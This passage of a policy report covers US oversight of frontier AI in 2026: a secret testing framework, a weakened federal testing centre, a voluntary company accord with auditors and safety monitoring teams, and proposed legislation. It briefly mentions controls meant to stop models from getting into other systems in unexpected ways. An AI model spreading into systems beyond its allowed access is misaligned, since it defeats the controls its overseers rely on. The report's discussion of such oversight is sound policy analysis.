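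Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that officials were deciding company by company without a law, a process or oversight. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process that Congress sets in law. The main argument for the government's approach is that it was fast. Officials acted within three days of the launch, and if the flaw had been serious, a slower process could have left it open to attackers for weeks. A law could allow a brief emergency suspension and still require officials to give reasons and hear an appeal soon after.

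### What has replaced them

The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary on earlier reporting by Axios, says the government is also withholding the companies involved, the criteria and the trusted partners.

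According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), large companies have read the framework, while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right has called for the framework to be published. Under the June order, any developer could ask whether its model is covered, but a developer that has not seen the criteria cannot plan for the answer. This matters most to developers who publish model weights, because they cannot recall them.

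Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a detailed test of cyberattack skills could help attackers. De Mooy accepts that governments should review such models before release, and cites export rules as a precedent for doing it more openly. Those rules have long set simple public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, so companies could work out their obligations while the government kept its methods classified. A public threshold for AI could work the same way, as a first screen before the classified tests.

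The government's own testing centre has become less independent. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's centre, now called CAISSI, as having no permanent leader and about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The centre has stopped publishing its research, so the public can no longer compare a decision to restrict a model with the centre's findings. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

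Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines that the companies and officials set at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

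These commitments deal with internal use more directly than the June restrictions did, because the controls are meant to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the accord depends on their willingness to follow it.

Congress is considering more binding arrangements. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Trahan co-wrote and OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, that the industry could capture such a system or use it as a "regulatory moat" against smaller competitors. Miranda Bogen, who directs the group's AI governance work, adds that testers cannot change what companies do unless someone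 has the power to act on the results.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes giving that power to a new expert agency with authority over safety testing, competition and data protection. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. An industry body could probably start sooner and hire more people who understand the models, but the companies it judged would have more influence over it. Under either plan, developers and excluded customers would at least know whom to ask for the reasons behind a decision.
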